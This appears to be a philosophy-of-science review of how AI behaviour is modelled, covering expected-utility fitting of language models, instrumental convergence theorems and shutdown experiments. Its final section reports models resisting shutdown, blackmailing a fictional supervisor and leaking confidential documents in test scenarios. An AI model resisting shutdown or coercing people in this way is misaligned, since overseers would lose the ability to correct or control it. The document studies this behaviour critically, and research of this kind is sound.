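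Mäki finds two different ideas in Friedman's phrase "as if". One is that the assumptions may be false as long as the predictions are right. The other is that things behave as if they were in a simplified world that contains only the important forces. On this second reading, the model describes a real cause, and its false assumptions exclude other causes. Mäki thinks Friedman should have compared profit maximization to gravity, the real force that physicists isolate by assuming a vacuum, rather than to the vacuum itself. An economist who says that firms maximize profit is then claiming that the desire for profit is one of managers' motives, and that their other motives make little difference in business.

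In 2000 the economist Robert Sugden gave another account, on which a model is an invented world and need not isolate anything. We reason from it to the real world much as someone who has studied several cities draws conclusions about another. The inference is reasonable if the invented world is credible, meaning that it could be real, given what we know about how things work. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, a standard example, residents don't mind living in a mixed area but move if too few of their neighbours share their skin colour, and the city ends up segregated. We can learn from this that a city can become segregated without anyone wanting it to. People who disagree about AI disagree about whether a world of utility-maximizing machines is credible in this sense.

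### The argument from exploitation

Friedman could appeal to the market to explain why firms would act like maximizers. The corresponding argument about AI appeals to exploitation. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, inspired it, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. If an agent's preferences violate completeness, transitivity, continuity or independence, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a certain loss.
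2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such exploitation.
3. So their preferences will meet all four conditions and, by the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, they will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

Bales adds that the conclusion is worth having only if it helps us predict what such systems will do.

The trades in the first step are called a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap. It starts with an apple and £1.

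| Trade | Item afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1p to swap the apple for a banana | Banana | 99p |
| Pays 1p to swap the banana for a carrot | Carrot | 98p |
| Pays 1p to swap the carrot for an apple | Apple | 97p |

After 33 rounds the agent has an apple and a single penny.

A similar argument supports completeness. The person who cannot rank law and music might swap the better-paid law job for music, and then music for the ordinary law job, because neither swap seems to leave them worse off. They would end up $1,000 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observed that such a person can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour, but notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects it for AI.

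Bales finds the first step unsupported in the case of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will never accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. It removes a risk with each penny, so it suffers no certain loss, though its behaviour may seem foolish. An AI system designed to promote wellbeing could behave like this if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

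The second step relies on the amount of work that will go into making AI systems capable. Developers will improve them, discard the weaker ones and use AI to speed up both, and a system that others can drain of money is not very capable. Bales thinks this reasoning has some force but proves too little. Companies face strong competition too, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles:

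| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards keep voting anyway, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

For an AI system, too, this protection may not justify the effort of keeping its preferences consistent. It is useful only against someone who knows the system's preferences, controls the goods in question and has no easier way to cheat it. Swindlers usually lie to their victims or know more than they do about the stock market, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against either. Keeping a large set of preferences consistent also takes computation that the system could use to understand the stock market instead. Bales also describes an AI with cyclic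 preferences that is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it must reverse or drop one of its own, such as its preference for C over A. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the first system's preferences.

Bales reaches a weaker conclusion, that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility than they would otherwise be, mainly in situations they are likely to meet and above all where exploitation is a serious risk. We don't know how close they will get.

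### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Even if the argument succeeded completely, its conclusion might be empty. The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in 2018, and Bales accepts it. Take any policy $\pi$ you like, and let $h$ be a complete history of everything that the agent observes and does. Now define a utility function for that policy:

$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

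If a utility function gives 1, its highest value, to every history in which an agent follows the policy $\pi$, then an agent that follows $\pi$ maximizes expected utility. For example, a chess program that resigns on its first move maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to games in which it does so. We therefore learn nothing about what an AI system will do from the fact that it will maximize some utility function over histories.

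The agent with the apple becomes a maximizer in the same way. Bales supposes that it values a banana at time 1 more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 more than a carrot at time 3. These preferences are not cyclic, and the agent is not exploited, since it has paid 3p for a sequence of events that it wanted. Describing outcomes finely enough to make every agent a maximizer therefore removes the loss described in the first step of the argument.

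To give the claim content, one has to restrict the utility function before seeing the behaviour. Suppose that utility depends only on the item and the money that the agent holds, and that more money is better. The three trades would then require

$$u(\text{apple}, 97) \ge u(\text{carrot}, 98) \ge u(\text{banana}, 99) \ge u(\text{apple}, 100)$$

But the agent prefers an apple and 100p to an apple and 97p, so no such function exists. An expected-utility maximizer of this kind would not make all three trades, so observing them would refute the hypothesis. Friedman's theory of the firm already has a restriction, which is that firms maximize money.

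For AI, Bales suggests looking for restrictions in current training methods, assuming future systems will descend from them, or arguing that capable systems will have fairly simple utility functions. Another possible restriction is that the goals are broad in scope, like a goal that counts every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many. Predictions that an AI would try to survive and gather resources need something like this last restriction. We must also restrict the agent's beliefs, since almost any action makes sense given a strange enough set of probabilities. All of this requires knowledge about the systems themselves, whereas the original argument was attractive because it seemed to need none. Bales suspects that we may learn more from a system's likely goals than from the fact that it fits the formula, and recommends using expected-utility models alongside several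 others.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can test whether a restricted utility function describes an existing system. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models on a list of 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and some AIs being granted Japanese citizenship. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so by default they sampled about 9,000, choosing the most informative as they went.

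They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the scaled difference into a probability by means of the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

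Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the preferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the preferences left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. Fits were generally better for more capable models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems have already emerged in AIs", including some that developers did not intend, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

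The triviality objection doesn't apply to this result, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and the fitted function could have failed to predict the remaining answers, as it did when the answers were random. The result is weaker evidence about completeness, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't reply that it is unable to compare them. Also, a model that always picks the first option gets a score of 50% for each pair when the researchers average over both orders, which looks the same as indifference.

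Other work casts doubt on how far the consistency extends. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports important inconsistencies in models' moral preferences when researchers phrase the same question in different ways. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models for amounts of money instead of choices. If a person would pay $40 for a kettle and $25 for a toaster, then $15 should make up for swapping the kettle for the toaster. The models' figures did not fit together in this way, and no single utility function could represent them faithfully. But the models were estimating what some person would pay, and a model can be bad at estimating another's preferences while having consistent preferences of its own.

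Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fit was even better, with an average accuracy of 94.4% on choices left out of the fitting. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt said that the work was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

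| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, and did when the prompt urged them to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome had no detectable effect. They did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the stakes altogether, as they might have if they didn't believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training could explain the drop even if the models had no general ranking of outcomes. An expected-utility maximizer with the fitted utilities should have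 tried harder for the outcomes it ranked higher, unless it thought that more effort had a downside or would make no difference.

Some evidence on behaviour is encouraging for as-if models. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and more capable models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates utilities from choices between actions with uncertain results, and finds that they describe models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences do. But these utilities are specific to particular tasks, whereas *Utility Engineering* looks for one ranking of everything.

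### What economists had to support their as-if models

Friedman thought the best evidence for profit maximization was its long record of predictions that nobody had managed to contradict, though he admitted that the record was scattered and hard to document. AI researchers have a shorter record but can add to it far more easily, because they can ask the same system the same question twenty times, which no economist can do with a firm. So far, though, they have been most successful at predicting answers to more questions of the same kind. Only a few studies have tested whether a system's answers predict its conduct, and the results are mixed.

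AI also has a selection process, which is in one respect clearer than the market's because developers write down the reward they train on. But selection supports an as-if model only for the behaviour it acts on. A language model trained to solve programming problems gets the same reward whether it would choose a kayak or a horse. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarities among models' utilities come from training on much the same text. That process is different from the removal of agents that lose money. Where selection acts, its effects should appear mainly in conditions like those of training, as Bales notes.

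The largest difference between these economic models and the exploitation argument is their stated domain. John Stuart Mill, whom Mäki quotes, wrote in 1836 that political economy doesn't cover conduct in which wealth isn't the main object. Friedman's billiard player is an expert at billiards, and nobody would use the equations that predict the player's shots to predict choices outside the game. The exploitation argument is supposed to cover every choice of any sufficiently advanced AI. People often want to apply it to a system with more power than any before it, in a situation that no test has reproduced. Hausman would want to check the model's assumptions in such a case.

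Mazeika and colleagues trained simple statistical tools, called linear probes, to predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on a small model, but on a model with 70 billion parameters they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. This shows that the information is present in the larger network. Testing whether the network uses it to choose would require changing that activity and seeing whether the choices change too.

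### As-if models and the three kinds of idealization

As-if models fit awkwardly into Weisberg's taxonomy. They fit best with one of his representational ideals, that of producing accurate output regardless of the mechanism. They aren't Galilean, because their users don't plan to replace the false account of the process with a better one. They aren't minimalist either, because a minimalist model must include the causes that make a difference, and users of as-if models describe only behaviour, not its causes. A single as-if model isn't a case of multiple-models idealization, but it can be one of the models in such a collection, which is roughly how Bales treats expected utility.

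The difficulty is smaller if, like Mäki, we regard the kinds as functions an idealization can perform. A fitted utility function can compactly summarize a language model's answers, and it fails as a summary if it mispredicts them. It can also serve as a hypothesis that the model has something like goals that produce its answers. In that case the idealization is minimalist, and it needs evidence about what happens when the supposed goals change. A researcher who fits utilities to answers about shutdown, and then warns that the model will resist shutdown because of those utilities, has moved from the first use to the second.

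## Minimalist idealization: instrumental convergence and what makes the difference

The warning that an AI system will resist shutdown because of its goals is a causal claim, and the best-known argument for it is very general. Whatever a machine's goals are, it can do nothing more to achieve them once its operators have switched it off. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued from such facts that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual candidates are staying in operation, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, improving technology and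 acquiring resources. Later writers often sum these up as power.

Bostrom wanted to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals nobody knows. According to his companion "orthogonality thesis", more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. So we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, but we may still be able to predict its intermediate aims. Bostrom points out limits to this argument, since an agent needs to survive only if its goal extends some way into the future, and software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy.

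The thesis does not refer to neural networks, training data or hardware, so it lends itself to a minimalist reading, on which goal-directed optimization is enough to produce power-seeking and a model can leave out the rest of the system. One can check such a claim with Strevens's test, by weakening one assumption of a derivation at a time and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. The test needs a derivation to start from, which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provided.

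### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and choose one of three other outcomes. We know nothing about what the agent values, so we draw the values of all four outcomes, including shutdown, independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. An optimal agent shuts down only if shutdown is the best of the four, so it keeps running with probability 3/4.

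The values needn't be independent. With any four different numbers, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them to the outcomes, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. In each of those six, swapping the value of shutdown with that of X, Y or Z gives three new assignments that make staying on optimal. No two swaps produce the same assignment, so staying on is optimal in 18 of the 24 cases.

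Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for Markov decision processes. If the options behind one action contain a relabelled copy of the options behind another, then under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. It follows that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time will not settle in any one particular state if it could settle in several others. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour escaping the nearest ghost, even though most are unrelated to the game's real score.

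The theorem also concerns power, which Turner and colleagues define as the average ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The average runs over reward functions $R$, and $V^*_R$ is the optimal value from the Bellman equation. The definition subtracts the reward of the present state because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to X, Y or Z and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power, whether or not it leaves anyone else worse off.

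### Removing optimality

No trained system of any complexity is optimal, so optimality is the first assumption to remove. A satisficer, an agent that accepts anything good enough, is one alternative. Suppose that it picks at random among all outcomes whose value exceeds some threshold. It treats the four outcomes alike except for their values, and we have drawn the values in the same way, so it is equally likely to end up with any of them. It too stays on with probability 3/4. (This assumes that at least one outcome is acceptable. With uniform values and a threshold of 0.5, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none is.)

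Other rules can be put through the same test:

| How the agent decides | Chance of staying on |
|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 3/4 |
| Takes an acceptable outcome at random | 3/4 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 3/4 |
| Takes any outcome at random, whatever its value | 3/4 |
| Takes whichever of the two first actions it values more for its own sake | 1/2 |
| Always shuts down | 0 |

The difference-maker in this example is therefore that the agent chooses by outcome, not that it is optimal. Even the agent in the fourth row, which has no preferences, usually stays on, because three of the four outcomes it might pick require it to stay on. It only needs to be able to bring about the outcome it has picked. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the difference between choosing actions and choosing outcomes by contrasting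 a driver who turns the steering wheel at random with one who drives to a random destination.

The two kinds of choice can lead to opposite results. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character has five possible first actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. An agent with random values for the actions themselves dies with probability 4/5. An agent that chooses among the game's possible later screens will nearly always climb down, because the character must be alive to reach almost all of those screens.

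Turner and Tadepalli call the general condition retargetability. A decision rule takes some parameter, such as a utility function, and returns a choice. Suppose that whenever a parameter setting leads to a result in set A, we can rearrange it in $n$ ways that each lead to a result in set B, and the rearranged settings are all distinct. Then, among the rearrangements of any setting, at least $n$ times as many favour B as favour A. In the shutdown example, $n$ is 3. The agent that always shuts down is not retargetable, because changing its parameter never changes what it does.

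Capability matters again when the parameter is the reward that developers use in training and the decision rule is the whole training process. DQN, an early method for learning Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change of reward could send its character elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later method, explores far more and beats the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks. They don't prove this, and they add that the danger is smaller if retargeting changes only a system's actions and not the final outcomes it brings about.

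*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence arguments picture an agent with one overriding goal, while evolved agents have many goals and settle conflicts between them by compromise or chance. For example, a dieter eats freely when hungry and remembers the diet when less hungry. The table answers part of this objection. In this example, an agent may weigh a dozen goals, pick better outcomes only somewhat more often than worse ones, and still stay on three times out of four. The objection is stronger for language models, whose answers, on the paper's account, are plausible continuations of a particular conversation. Picking a continuation because it is plausible is not choosing by outcome. The theorem can't settle whether training has taught a model to choose by outcome during a long task, which has to be tested by experiment.

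### Removing the later choice

The example also assumes that if the agent stays on, it gets to choose among X, Y and Z. Suppose instead that chance picks one of them, each with probability 1/3. The agent then compares the value of shutdown with the average value of X, Y and Z. If the distribution of values is symmetric, the two are equally likely to be higher, and the probability of staying on falls to 1/2.

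In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves a general result of this kind about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we draw at random. The draws are independent, have the same average for every possible world, and are symmetric about that average. In any single decision, however complicated, Sia is then as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, with no bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

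With three or more acts, Sia's choices do become biased towards acts that leave less to chance, a bias that isn't on Bostrom's list. Suppose one act has a certain result, another leads to either of two equally likely results, and a third leads to any of four. If the values of the results follow a bell curve, Sia takes the first act with a probability of about 38%, the second with 33% and the third with 29%. Averaging over many results tends to produce a middling value, so the act with a certain result is more often the best of the three (and also more often the worst). Gallow notes that this bias could count against survival, because keeping a novel and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than switching it off.

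When decisions come in sequence, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that offer more choices later, as in the shutdown example, and a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth, but that these biases support a prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

Gallow also objects to Bostrom's step from what would help an agent to what it will pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt costs too much time and would probably fail. The shutdown example shows how much costs matter. Let values be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that staying on takes an amount $c$ off whichever outcome the agent reaches, perhaps because it has to outwit its operators first. The probability that an optimal agent stays on is then

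$$\tfrac{3}{4} - c + \tfrac{c^4}{4}$$

This is 55% at a cost of 0.2 and 45% at 0.3. Gallow argues that anyone who expects such costs to be small for a superintelligence like Sia has already assumed something about her desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want.

### How far ignorance about goals can take us

Tarsney (2025) defends more of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney's random agent maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the random agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every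 direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Survival often has this advantage, since an agent that stays on can usually get the results of its own shutdown by doing nothing. If the agent in the example could still shut down later without losing anything, staying on would never be worse than shutting down. The agent would strictly prefer staying on with probability 3/4 and toss a coin otherwise, so it would stay on with probability 7/8. Tarsney makes a similar argument for information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so learning cannot shrink the range of available lotteries.

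That argument leaves out other agents who predict what the learner will do. In a case Gallow describes, a reliable predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips yesterday if it foresaw that the agent would hand one back today. An agent that knows what the predictor did gains nothing by handing one back, so it won't, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. An agent that follows evidential decision theory and plans around its later choices will give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. It then hands one back and expects to end up with 9 instead of 0.

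Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent is likely to prefer. Suppose an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6.

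| The agent's values | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the option that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers the option with a better chance of the best outcome. Neither option is more powerful for both agents, so we have to know something about an agent's goals to predict its choice.

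Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most expected-utility maximizers unless they expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying to get it. The thesis may predict little in a world of many competing agents, none of which can hope to dominate, so the environment is also a difference-maker.

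### Are all goals equally likely?

Every result so far treats rearranged goals alike, which is reasonable only if we know nothing about where the goals came from. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that we do know something, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting the ways its values could be rearranged across outcomes. Someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make a decent person any more likely to commit one, because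 that person's values came from upbringing and moral learning, not from shuffling. Thorstad expects the same to hold for a superintelligence with even imperfect moral learning.

The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states, and the agent counts sheep slightly differently in each. There are now twelve outcomes, and only three require the agent to stay out of Dreamland, so by the earlier reasoning it stays out with probability 1/4. If this reasoning is right, developers can make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. One could object that a sensible agent would value all nine states about equally, but then we can't count X, Y and Z as separate outcomes either until we know that the agent cares about the differences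 between them. If it doesn't, it stays on with probability 1/2.

I think this is the most serious difficulty for the minimalist reading, because relaxing the assumption of optimality doesn't remove it. A defender of the count has to explain why the real world offers more outcomes *that matter to the agent* on one side than on the other. For many goals that is easy to believe. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make many different quantities if it stays on, and none if it doesn't. But this explanation relies on a fact about the machine's goals, and the thesis was supposed not to need one.

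Thorstad's own optimism about goals also needs evidence. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal shows that a model can understand an instruction better than a literal-minded optimizer would, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do, since models don't always act on the preferences they state.

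Showing that an agent would seek power is not enough to show that it would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad separates the claims that power would help many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. Similarly, an agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. Tarsney adds that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, all four have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

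### Must an agent keep its goal?

Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve its present goal because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. He allows exceptions, however. For instance, an agent might change its goal to win the trust of a trading partner, or drop a part of its goal that takes up too much memory and will hardly ever matter.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the argument itself. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose a machine wants paperclips until noon and then gives up that goal for staples. After noon it makes no paperclips, but it no longer wants any, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. On this view, giving up a goal is never instrumentally irrational, even when keeping it would be useful.

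If changing its goal is an action like any other, then just before noon a machine that still wants paperclips can foresee that the change will lead to fewer of them. An expected-utility maximizer ranks whole futures by its present utility function, so it would refuse unless the change had some other benefit. This is presumably why Gallow, who uses expected utility, does find a bias towards keeping one's desires. The timing problem applies more strongly to agents that are rational in a weaker sense, which pursue whatever goal they have at the moment without ranking distant futures. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to protect its goal. Goal preservation therefore depends on how far into the future the agent cares about, as well as on its having a goal.

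### Dangerous plans and how an agent chooses among them

Some people who expect disaster from AI think the danger lies in the set of possible plans rather than in the agent. They expect that if a plan were picked at random from all those that would achieve some enormously ambitious goal, such as running a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, whoever or whatever had picked it. This differs from instrumental convergence because it is a claim about most plans for one goal, not about most goals.

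But the set of successful plans doesn't determine which one an agent chooses. Suppose that 99% of the successful plans are dangerous. An agent that takes the first successful plan it finds will choose a dangerous one 99% of the time. An agent that examines each plan and reliably rejects the dangerous ones will look through about a hundred, on average, to find a safe one. The world determines how much extra work safety takes, or how much success an agent must give up for it, but whether the agent makes that tradeoff depends on how it selects plans. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also depends on how the agent selects, since retargetability is a property of the rule that turns goals into choices.

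One reply is that a claim about most plans may still be a good first explanation. For example, two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, and someone closes it. We can be sure that the left container won't hold more than 55% of the molecules, because so few arrangements of the molecules put that many there. With only 10,000 molecules, the chance is already less than one in $10^{22}$. In principle, a device could track the molecules and work the door fast enough to let them through in one direction only, but nobody thinks this possibility spoils the explanation.

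The explanation works for gas because an ordinary person closing a door takes no account of where the molecules are. To explain an AI's behaviour in the same way, we would need evidence that its training and planning take equally little account of harm. Developers try to make both take account of it, so the comparison may fail. Still, the proportion of plans that are dangerous matters even if the agent checks them. If dangerous plans outnumber safe ones by a hundred to one, a check that lets through one dangerous plan in a hundred and never rejects a safe one will accept about as many dangerous plans as safe ones.

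## Experiments on whether goal pursuit drives power-seeking in language models

If goal pursuit makes a system seek power, then giving it a goal should produce power-seeking, removing the goal should end it, and other changes should matter much less. Researchers have tested this on language models many times since 2025. They have to rule out competing explanations. A model may resist shutdown because its instructions seem to require it, in which case the wording of those instructions should matter most. It may also be imitating a character, since its training texts include many stories about machines that fight to survive. Or its later training may have rewarded similar behavior.

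### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models. Each model worked at an invented company as an agent, a system that acts through tools such as email. In the best-known scenario, the model could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

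Lynch and colleagues separately varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal and whether the company was about to replace the model. Either factor alone was enough to make models misbehave. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a goal conflict alone led models to leak confidential documents, and that the threat of replacement alone also led to harmful actions.

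The leaks support goal pursuit as the difference-maker, because they occurred even without a threat to the model. The replacement condition is harder to interpret. In that condition, the researchers gave the model no explicit goal, and the emails described a successor with the same priorities and better performance. An agent that cared only about the company's work should have welcomed the successor, but most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that they doubted the description of the successor, which would give them a goal-based reason to resist. Others immediately stated that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues could not determine whether the blackmail came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

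The models may also have noticed that the story was contrived. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. The rating doesn't mean that the risk is small. None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use.

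### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, tested 13 models in a simpler situation. They asked each model to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command whenever it wanted the next one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

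Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues note that the placement of the instruction also changed how often models resisted, so the figures may come from different versions of the prompt.

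Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, rebuilt the environment in 2025 to find out why models behaved this way. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

| Condition | Share of runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
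| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

(The first figure doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save its answers first.)

They concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did. The last row, however, also fits goal pursuit. There, the model still faces shutdown but has no unfinished task, and the resistance disappears. In the row above, the threat to the model is much worse, but the resistance doesn't change. The experiment therefore supports pursuit of the assigned task over survival as an end in itself. Ambiguity and goal pursuit are compatible explanations here, because the ambiguity was about which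 of two assigned goals came first.

The experiment does not show how a model would treat a goal that was not stated in its prompt. A developer who writes a goal into a prompt can also write in its limits, and these models obeyed the limits once they were clear. There may be no equally simple way to limit a goal that a model has picked up in training. Another complication is that in a third of the runs where Gemini received no advance instructions and failed to comply, its written reasoning considered that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

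Thorstad adds that the study used a single task in which no model did significant harm, and that the problem was largely limited to Grok 4, so the study provides little evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe.

### Newer tests with many scenarios

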